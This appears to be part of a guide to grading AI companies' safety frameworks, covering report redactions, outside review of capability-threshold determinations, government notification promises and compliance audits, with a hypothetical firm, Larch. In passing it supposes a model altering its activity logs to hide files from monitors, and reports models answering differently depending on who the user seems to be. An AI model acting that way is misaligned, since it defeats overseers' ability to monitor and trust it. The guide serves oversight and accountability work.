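The first redaction removes two pages of attack steps from the sample task in the break-in test. A note in the gap explains that the steps exploit a flaw in a real router that the manufacturer hasn't fixed. A tester from an independent security firm has read the pages and publicly confirmed that they match Larch's description. Larch will publish them 90 days after the manufacturer fixes the flaw. This redaction scores 100% on every question.

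Larch also redacts its account of how hard the testers pushed the model, labeling it "proprietary methods". Part of that account might help a rival, such as how Larch gave the model extra training for the test. But the redaction also covers the number of tries and the time limit, which would be of little use to a competitor. A government office has the full text but has published nothing, and Larch has no plan to release it. The answers are 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%, so the mark is 50%. Larch could improve the mark by restoring the number of tries and the time limit.

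The last redaction hides the score on the filter test. Larch writes that the filters "met our standard" and that it removed the number for security reasons. But the number wouldn't show an attacker how to get past the filters, and Larch has already disclosed in its framework that the filters may miss up to 5 requests in 100. The security reason therefore doesn't justify the redaction, so the mark is 0%. An auditor has seen the score without commenting on it, and Larch promises to publish it in next year's report. If the grader had averaged the answers, these two facts would have raised the mark to 62.5%, higher than the mark for the partly justified redaction.

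Suppose that, without redactions, Larch would have earned full marks on the ten-item checklist for test reports. The break-in test loses nothing for redacting the attack steps and half a point for redacting the testers' methods, which leaves 9.5 out of 10. The filter test loses one point for redacting its score and three more because, without the score, readers can't use a margin of error, use a comparison with other filters, or check the conclusion. That leaves 6 out of 10. Because the release depends on the filters, the whole report gets 60%. Larch could bring the filter test back up to 10 out of 10 by publishing its score.

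## Grading outside review of threshold determinations

A company can publish a full report, justify every redaction and still draw the wrong conclusion from its tests. The grader therefore has to find out whether anyone outside the company examined the threshold determination, and which mistakes those reviewers could have caught.

### Five steps and five kinds of review

To make a determination, a company chooses its tests, draws out the model's abilities, reads the results, judges the safeguards and decides. Suppose Larch's fourth model gets into 4 of the 20 practice networks, and the filters stop 96 of 100 attack requests. Larch concludes that the model is below the threshold, keeps the filters as a precaution and puts the model on sale. It has made a mistake at every step:

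1. None of the practice networks has any employees, so the model never had the chance to trick one into giving up a password.
2. The model got only one try at each network.
3. The testing software crashed in three of the runs, and Larch counted these as failures by the model.
4. All 100 attack requests were in English.
5. Larch took 4 out of 20 as proof that the true success rate is below 25%, although the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 42%.

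The table ranks what an outsider could do about this, from the least effective kind of review to the most effective.

| Kind of review | Mistakes it would probably catch | Mistakes it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun Larch's tests | The crashes | The other four |
| Comment on the test plan | The missing employees, the single try and the English-only requests | The crashes and the overconfident decision |
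| Review the written argument | The overconfident decision, and any other mistake the text reveals | Whatever Larch left out, such as the crashes |
| Run new tests | The missing employees, the single try and the English-only requests | The crashes and the overconfident decision |
| Reach a separate verdict, using Larch's records, interviews with staff and new tests | All five | Anything that neither the records nor the tests show |

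Rerunning the tests catches the least because an outsider who follows Larch's procedure also repeats Larch's mistakes. It is still a good check on fraud and luck, but it settles close cases slowly. If the model got into 20 networks in 100 attempts over five runs, the confidence interval would be about 13% to 29%, which includes the 25% threshold.

Comments on the plan catch the same three mistakes here as new tests do, but new tests are worth more. Larch could more easily ignore a reviewer who thinks one try is too few than a tester who gave the model three tries and watched it get into 10 networks. Comments have the advantage of coming early, when the plan is easy to change and nobody knows which result a change would favor.

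Someone who reviews the written argument can see how the company got from its results to its decision. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reviewer can therefore find that a company was right for inadequate reasons, which matters because the same reasoning may fail for the next model.

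The weakness of such reviews is that the company writes most of what the reviewer reads. After an earlier review in 2025, METR cautioned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them. Some reviews are also much less thorough than others. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight.

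An outside evaluator can judge separately whether the model has reached the threshold. This is the most effective kind of review because the evaluator doesn't have to accept any of the company's steps. It also gives the public two answers that are easy to compare. If Larch says no and the evaluator says yes, the public can see that the disagreement needs explaining.

This ranking suits thresholds that concern what a model can do. Records and interviews count for more when a threshold concerns the speed of a company's research, because outsiders can't learn much about that by testing a model.

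A review by the company's own AI may be useful, but it earns no credit as outside review because the company built the reviewer. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

### What companies promise and what Europe requires

SaferAI's rubric has criteria for two of these kinds of review: vetting test methods and replicating tests. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 25% for vetting of capability tests. For replication, they gave Anthropic 50% and OpenAI 25%. Anthropic's promise added less than 0.4 points to its total score.

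The two criteria carry equal weight, which is questionable because vetting would catch three of Larch's mistakes and a strict rerun would catch only one. But a company can also earn credit under the replication criterion when outsiders run the tests in its place, and they may run them more thoroughly. A company earns no credit under either criterion for an outside verdict on the determination itself, so a grader who wants to credit one has to add a criterion for it.

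The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index is the best comparison of what companies actually do. Half of its risk assessment indicators concern testing and review by outsiders. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with various external testers. The lead is narrow, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+.

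The institute's survey had six questions about external testing before deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, but the panel had only public evidence for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Those four may have lost some credit for testing they did not disclose. Z.ai answered the survey and still got an F for risk assessment. A grader should treat the answers as the companies' own accounts and look for a report by the tester that confirms them.

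The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

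The exception for similar models is more worrying because the company itself makes the comparison. Larch's fourth model got into 4 networks, the same number as its first, so Larch could call the two similarly safe based on a badly designed test. The exception for a failed search at least has a drawback for the company. If Larch took the uncertainty seriously, it would assume the true success rate was near the top of the confidence interval, at 42%, and treat the model as having reached the threshold.

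The rule also concerns evaluations of the model, which a company can have without asking an outside party to review its threshold determination. A grader can give credit for the evaluations and still note that the review is missing.

### METR and Anthropic, August to November 2026

The most detailed public example of a separate verdict concerns the speed of Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides the threshold into two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting such progress.

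In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the effect below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

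METR read the private version. From 12 August to 29 October it also had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and researchers who could explain the numbers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which also includes forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

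METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

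Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 and thought the company was much further from its threshold. Checking the public report for false statements could not have revealed this problem, so finding it took someone who could compare the two versions.

The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this score had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions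 about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled, this would mean that without AI's help it would have been roughly 1.2 times the earlier rate.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for a threshold like this. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Suppose a score rose by an average of 10 points a year in the earlier period, by 13 a year in that period's fastest sustained stretch, and by 19 a year now. Progress would be 1.9 times the earlier average but only about 1.5 times the fastest stretch, which is the baseline the threshold uses. An outside reviewer who accepted the company's baseline without checking it could still reach the wrong verdict, even if every later calculation were correct.

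Readers of the assessment could not follow all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He defended them by saying that the information had commercial value and could speed up rivals' research.

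Outside assessments don't always lose this much to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that METR noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Research speed may be harder to discuss in public, because evidence that research has accelerated can also show how it accelerated.

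Zinner traces how Anthropic's filings changed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it disclosed that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the company's research is heading.

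The order of events doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had most of the same data, and before METR published anything, it had told investors that the threshold might be close. METR more clearly added to the public record. Without METR, readers would not have known about the figure of 1.97, the more hesitant wording of the private report, or an important part of the trend. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of released models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the scores of unreleased models rule out this reading.

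The redactions removed some of what readers would need to check the November determination. Anthropic based the determination partly on expectations, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration could continue. The filing also doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, saw only the public version and concluded from it that the threshold had already been crossed. The public text gave her enough detail to form an opinion, but she couldn't know whether the missing evidence supported it.

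A grader can be somewhat less suspicious when a company finds that it has met a threshold than when it finds that it hasn't. Meeting a threshold usually brings extra duties, so a company has little reason to claim this falsely. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's share sale could be the largest ever, and investors may like a company whose products speed up its own research. A finding that a threshold has been met therefore still deserves a check when it could also help the company's business.

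### Do outsiders have the time, skill and access?

Companies can object that a proper review takes too long. METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. A company that releases a new model every month or two can't wait eleven weeks for each one.

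It doesn't have to, because much of the work carries over from one model to the next. Experts can comment on a test plan once and later comment only on changes to it. A company can also have outsiders approve an argument for a range of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report in which Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to later models within a specified scope. Larch's reviewers could approve its filters for any model that gets into 12 networks or fewer. A model that got into 10 would then need only a quick check that it was within the range, while one that got into 15 would need a new review. Outsiders should also make the quick check, because Larch could otherwise keep its models in range by testing them badly.

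The objection about skill is partly right. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Few organizations could assemble such a team.

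Many important mistakes don't take much expertise to find. METR needed only careful reading and some statistics to see that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. Larch's reviewers could notice the English-only requests without knowing how to build a filter. Outsiders may also know more than the company about the danger, as a virologist does about laboratory work. In the hardest cases, insiders struggle too. METR reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A company whose own staff can't agree on what the evidence means has more reason to ask for another opinion.

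The strongest objection concerns access, which the company controls. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. METR's interviews support him. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Benchmark scores would not have revealed that change. A grader should therefore check whether the evaluator had interviews as well as files, and check the terms of the evaluator's contract separately.

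Even full access to a model may not give an outsider the same results as the company. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an AI lab employee. If Larch's staff and an outside tester get different scores, the model may have treated them differently, so the grader shouldn't assume that either cheated. This is also a reason for both to run tests, since a company that tests only with its own staff might never see how the model behaves with outsiders.

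### Marking the review

The marks in this guide follow the ranking of the five kinds of review.

| Mark | What outsiders did |
|---|---|
| 100% | Published their own verdict on whether the model reached the threshold or the safeguards suffice, based on records, interviews and, where the threshold concerns an ability, their own tests |
| 80% | Designed and ran new tests |
| 60% | Reviewed the full written argument and the results behind it |
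| 40% | Commented on the test plan, and the company published its response |
| 20% | Reran the company's tests |
| 0% | Nothing, or nothing the company has disclosed |

The grader halves the mark for any review that outsiders finish after release, takes the highest resulting mark, and adds 10 points for each other kind of review. The extra points reward a company for combining reviews that catch different mistakes. The total can't exceed 90% without a separate verdict, and a separate verdict earns no extra points because it already includes the other kinds of review.

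Suppose experts comment on Larch's test plan before the fourth model's release, and a security firm runs new tests a month after it. The comments earn 40%. The new tests also earn 40%, because they came too late to earn the 80% they would have earned before release. Larch gets 10 more points for the second kind of review, for a total of 50%. If the firm had finished before release, Larch would have got 90% and might also have learned in time that its model could get into 10 networks.

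Anthropic's August determination would get 50%. METR published a separate verdict on it, but almost four months after the date the determination covered, when the models were already in use. METR concluded only that a crossing was plausible, which shouldn't lower Anthropic's grade, because an evaluator has to be free to report that the evidence is unclear.

The November determination is harder to grade. METR had estimated the pace of progress five days earlier and had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts, but its reports did not include a review of the argument for the determination, which Anthropic had not yet announced. Anthropic told investors that more reports would follow. Until outsiders have reviewed the argument in one of them, a grader should give the determination a provisional 0% and note that METR's earlier work covers part of the same evidence.

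## Grading commitments to notify governments

METR could tell the public that Anthropic's research had probably doubled in speed, but it couldn't make the company act, as governments sometimes can. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. Officials can act sooner if a company tells them about a danger, so graders look at what it has promised to report.

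### Thresholds, incidents and departures

A company can notify a government that a model has reached a capability threshold, that a serious incident has occurred, or that the company has departed from its own framework. Any of these events can happen without the others. Larch's second model reached the threshold when it broke into 9 practice networks, but it harmed nobody. If the sales team had then given customers access before the filters passed, Larch would have departed from its framework without causing an incident. A serious incident could also occur at a company that had followed its framework, for example if a thief stole a model that was below every threshold.

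Notice that a model has reached a threshold is the most valuable because it can arrive before any harm. Notice of an incident comes too late for the first victims but may protect others. From notice that a company has departed from its framework, officials learn that the framework no longer describes what the company does.

SaferAI's rubric covers commitments to notify governments unevenly. Notice about thresholds is part of the criterion on sharing evaluation results. Notice about incidents falls partly under a criterion on escalation procedures, which also covers how the company limits the harm and is worth about 1.6% of the total. No criterion specifically asks a company to tell a government that it has broken its framework. Another criterion combines sharing with governments and sharing with industry peers, although warning a competitor doesn't inform anyone with legal powers. The Frontier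 Model Forum lists confusion over concepts such as information sharing and incident reporting among the core obstacles to building good channels.

Departures are the least sensitive of the three, so a company can often publish them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses besides its late tests. For example, some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required. The disclosure was specific and candid, but it came from a review of the policy's whole first year, too late for an official who needed to know about a lapse when it happened.

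### Marking the wording

A grader can mark four features of each promise and then adjust for how firmly the company has committed itself.

| Feature | 100% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that outsiders could later check, such as a test score or a formal determination | An event that depends on the company's view of how serious it is | None, or "where appropriate" |
| Recipient | A named office | A type of body, such as "relevant authorities" | None |
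| Deadline | A fixed time from a defined starting point | "Promptly" or "immediately" | None |
| Content | A list of what the notice will include | The bare fact that the event occurred | Not specified |

The grader averages the four marks, then multiplies the average by 1 if the company says it "will" notify, by 0.5 if it "aims to", and by 0.25 if it "may". Firmness works better as a multiplier than as a fifth feature, because a detailed description of a notice is worth little if the company can decide not to send it.

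xAI's promise to notify law enforcement of an imminent threat shows the effect. The February 2025 draft gets 50% for its trigger, 50% for its recipient, 50% for "immediately" and nothing for content, an average of about 38%. The August version has no deadline, which lowers the average to 25%, and xAI only "may" notify, which lowers the mark to 6%.

### The 2025 promises and later evidence

Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies on sharing information with governments and peers, and seven got 25% or less. The table compares some of these scores with the evidence on government notification in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index.

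| Company | 2025 score | Wording behind the score | Evidence in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Will notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than baseline protections | A separate compliance framework describes how staff classify incidents and report them by the legal deadlines |
| G42 | 90% | Shares threat intelligence with industry and "more detailed information" with the UAE government | Not covered |
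| Amazon | 75% | Shares threat information with other developers and government agencies | Not covered |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | "Aims" to inform "appropriate government authorities" | The same aim, quoted from version 3.0 of its framework |
| xAI | 25% | "May notify" law enforcement | No commitment found |
| OpenAI | 10% | Mentions working with governments without specifying what it would share | "No policy": nothing in writing requires it to notify any outside body |

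Anthropic's 90% is the least safe score to reuse because it rests partly on a trigger in version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that referred to a ladder of safety levels. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic stopped specifying escalating levels when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. A grader therefore has to check whether version 3.4, in force since July, still contains the promise to notify governments, and give no credit for it if it is gone. The compliance framework adds an incident commander and a response team, but it covers incidents and doesn't replace a promise about thresholds.

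Google DeepMind's wording needs a similar check, because the company issued version 3.1 in April 2026 and the index quotes the previous version. The quoted promise applies only if a model has reached a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If Google DeepMind believed its safeguards worked, it would not have to tell officials about a model that had reached the threshold. Under the guide above, the promise gets 50% for its trigger, 50% for its recipient, 0% for its deadline and 100% for its content, because the company lists the types of information it would share. The average is 50%, which is halved to 25%. Anthropic's old promise would get 50%, because it was firm but had a vague recipient and no deadline.

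G42 scored high for a different kind of commitment. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote describe a continuing exchange of information and name no event that would require the company to contact officials. Such an exchange is useful, but G42 could keep its promise and still say nothing when officials most needed to hear from it.

The two graders also read xAI's August 2025 document differently. Stelling and colleagues gave some credit for the words "may notify", while the Future of Life Institute recorded no commitment. Both readings are defensible, which is a good reason to publish a document's wording next to its mark.

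OpenAI's overall grades make it easy to overlook that it had no policy for notifying governments. The company scored 75% in 2025 for sharing evaluation results, mostly with the public, and the index gave it a B- for information sharing, a domain where government notification is only one part of one of ten indicators. The institute does recommend that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold. The institute's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so a grader should look for newer commitments before using any of these entries.

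### What the law already requires

The deadlines for reporting incidents, as the Future of Life Institute summarizes them, differ in length and in when the clock starts.

| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours | Optional amended report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 24 hours | Not specified in the summary |
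| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within the same range | Updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |

The EU Code is also the most specific about content. A report has to include the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's part in the events, the root cause and what the company has done about it. Few companies could establish a root cause in two days, so the later updates to the report matter. SB 53 lets companies amend their reports, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. Under both sets of rules, a company can report an incident before it fully understands what happened.

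Suppose an engineer at Larch discovers on 1 March 2027 that a model in ordinary use has been altering its activity logs to hide files from the company's monitors. On 8 March, Larch's safety committee decides this is a critical safety incident. Larch notifies both states on 10 March and publishes an account on 1 June.

Larch met California's deadline, which is 16 March even counting from the engineer's findings. New York's deadline depends on when Larch had a reasonable belief. If the engineer's findings were enough, Larch had until 4 March and was six days late. If the belief became reasonable only when the committee met, the deadline was 11 March and Larch was a day early. A promise to notify "within 72 hours" should therefore specify whose knowledge starts the period. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 omits this detail and describes a deadline 15 days after the incident itself,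 which could pass before a company noticed a theft.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under the two state laws, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If someone copied Larch's weights and hadn't yet hurt anyone, Larch might have nothing to report. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. A broad definition may be hard to apply, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported under it. Companies can reduce the problem by giving examples, such as "any copying of model weights by an unauthorized person".

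Reaching a capability threshold doesn't by itself trigger any of these incident rules, though officials may learn of it in other ways. In Europe, the AI Office receives the full model report. In California, large developers report on catastrophic risks from internal use, which Williams and Freund say they do quarterly. If a model crossed a threshold the day after one report, the developer could go three months without reporting it and might release the model in that time.

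The law is even weaker on departures from frameworks. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to follow their own frameworks, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether they do. The group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company that promised to report its own departures would therefore be offering information the state can't easily get elsewhere.

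### Should repeating the law earn marks?

A promise to "report incidents as the law requires" adds nothing to a company's legal duties, so a grader who gives it full marks rewards the company for being regulated. The index comes close to doing this for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because its only evidence on notification for them is Chinese rules that require providers to report unlawful content and misuse. The institute notes that these rules don't deal directly with catastrophic events. They also aren't evidence of what the companies would do voluntarily.

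A commitment that repeats the law still has some value. A written procedure makes it more likely that an engineer who finds a problem knows whom to call. A commitment can also outlast the law or apply where the law doesn't. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, describes a federal bill, FRONTIER, that would require incident reports but also override state law in three areas, so current deadlines may not last.

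A sensible compromise is to give at most 25% to a promise that only repeats the law. The company can earn more by setting a shorter deadline, reporting near misses, or covering less powerful models, whose incidents California encourages but doesn't require developers to report. A promise weaker than the law should get nothing. Meta, for instance, says it will give authorities summaries of its internal-use risk assessments "as appropriate", while California requires such reports on a schedule. Meta also promises faster updates if it sees an unprecedentedly rapid increase in relevant capabilities, which should be graded separately.

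Suppose Larch makes three promises. It will send a named government office the test scores and planned safeguards within seven days of a model reaching a threshold, which earns 100%. It will report incidents as the law requires, which earns 25%. It also says it "may" inform regulators of serious departures from its framework. This third promise gets 50% each for trigger and recipient and nothing for deadline or content. Those four scores average 25%, which is then reduced to a quarter of that, or 6%. Larch's overall mark is the average for the three promises, 44%. A grader who gives threshold notice double weight, because it can prevent harm and the law does less to require it, would give Larch 58%.

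### Telling officials in private

Private notice, a form of tiered disclosure, has clear advantages. Larch could send officials the logs its model had altered and explain how the model altered them, without revealing the method to anyone else. It could also notify them sooner, since it wouldn't first have to decide which passages were safe to publish. Officials might then warn other developers or potential victims.

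These benefits depend on the recipient's power and skill. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, but that duty doesn't give it the power to stop a release. The recipient may also lack the skill to interpret a report. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the most dangerous abilities, and that a federal plan would leave a government center to develop them later with the companies it measures. An official who reads that a model broke into 9 of 20 networks may have to rely on Larch to explain the result.

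*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that the agency receiving an incident report also help amend the company's security and safety procedures. This would give notification more practical effect, but the agency would need enough expertise to improve on the company's own ideas.

A government may have the powers and still be reluctant to use them, especially if it is also a customer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defense partnerships. Commitments also differ in which government is to be notified. Anthropic's old promise was to notify the United States, and G42's is to notify the United Arab Emirates. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.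 A company that sells worldwide should explain how it will decide which governments to notify.

The public can rarely tell whether a company has notified a government. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information under their agreement on threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum didn't disclose which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident it concerned. The agreement is also between companies, so the announcement doesn't show that any of them notified a government.

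Even a well-documented case can leave the same gap. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, eight days after warning investors that this might be imminent. The dates don't establish whether a safety agency was told before investors were.

Companies can close most of this gap without revealing anything sensitive by publishing a receipt for each notice. For example, Larch could publish "Discovered 1 March, confirmed 8 March, reported to California and New York 10 March." If even the existence of an incident is sensitive, the company can withhold the receipt until it has fixed the problem. The agency should also confirm the date, because a company that missed a deadline has an obvious reason to misreport it.

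## Grading independent audits of adherence

A dated receipt can show that Larch notified an official on time, but most promises in a framework leave no public record. Someone independent has to check inside the company to find out whether it kept them.

### Passing one review and failing another

A company can pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review on the same evidence, because the reviewer takes the company's framework as given in the first and judges the framework itself in the second.

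Larch's framework requires its filters to stop at least 95 of 100 attack requests before customers get a dangerous model. A compliance reviewer sees from a test record that the filters stopped 96, confirms from the access logs that no customer had early access, and passes the company. An adequacy reviewer considers that a criminal would reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of getting through, the criminal's chance of success is 56% after 20 attempts and 95% after 75. Larch has no rule for suspending users who keep trying, so the adequacy reviewer fails the company.

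A company can break its framework without doing much harm. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, it violated its policy but probably didn't make anyone less safe. A useful compliance report therefore describes how serious each lapse was.

Homewood and colleagues use "review" for voluntary checks against a company's own policy, and explain that "audit" usually implies a legal duty, a more formal procedure and greater assurance. Companies and legislators use the words more loosely, so a grader should identify the type of review by what the reviewer agreed to check, rather than by its name.

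### Six decisions about a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues divide the planning of a compliance review into six decisions and suggest three levels of ambition for each. They think leading companies could manage either of the two lower levels in their first review.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
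| What they see | Documents about how the company means to govern itself, such as board minutes | Also records of its procedures, and staff interviews | Also records of daily operations and technical systems |
| How they assess compliance | Grade the framework's commitments as written | Turn the main commitments into a short list of checks | Use a detailed list of checks |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for major customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary, with fuller results for the same groups |
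| What follows from a failure | No delay to any release | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| When | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Possible reviewers differ in their skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. AI evaluation firms such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review. Pairing the two fills both gaps, but it can blur responsibility if each firm assumes that the other checked something. If a law firm does the review, attorney-client privilege may protect sensitive findings. A grader should be wary of this, because privilege could also keep bad findings from the public.

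The evidence a reviewer sees largely determines which violations the reviewer can find. Suppose Larch's sales team gave 3 of 40 customers access before the filters passed. Board minutes would show only that Larch had adopted the rule. Approval emails might show that a manager had signed off, and the access logs would show the dates. Even with the logs, a reviewer who checked 10 randomly chosen customers would have a 59% chance of finding at least one of the three. Checking 20 would raise the chance to 88%.

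Interviews can direct the reviewer to the right logs, and Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they hadn't reported to senior management. But staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, because a delayed release would cost them money, or because they worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Private interviews, whistleblower protections and a clear explanation of what staff may disclose all help. Wider access adds some security risk, which the company can limit with the precautions it would use for other sensitive visitors.

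Staff may be more open with a reviewer if the findings stay private, but outsiders then get no assurance. If the company publishes a summary, the reviewer should write it, because readers may suspect that a company's own summary leaves out the worst findings.

Before a review begins, the company should decide what it will do if the review finds a failure. Larch, for example, might promise not to release a new model until it has fixed any fault in its customer access controls. Homewood and colleagues allow the company to act only on findings it agrees with. This may be reasonable when a reviewer has made a mistake, but it could also let the company dismiss an inconvenient finding. A grader should give more credit if someone outside management settles such disputes. Even the comprehensive option doesn't delay releases over every lapse, which seems sensible because a late report shouldn't have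 the same consequences as a missing filter.

Annual reviews are standard in many industries, but a developer that releases a model every two months will release six between reviews. Employees may also behave better around the expected date. If a planned release triggered the review, that better behavior would coincide with the release, though companies will resist anything that might delay a launch. A reasonable compromise is an annual review plus an extra one after a serious incident.

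### One vague sentence, three checks

Suppose Larch's framework includes the sentence "We will keep our filters effective after release." Two reviewers with the same evidence could disagree about whether Larch kept this commitment, because Larch hasn't defined "effective" or said how often it will check.

The usual solution is to translate the commitment into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that change the level of risk. The reviewer then tests whether each one exists and works.

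| Control | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Every 30 days, testers who didn't build the filters send 100 new attack requests to the model on sale. | Dated test results, the requests themselves, and a list showing which team each tester belongs to |
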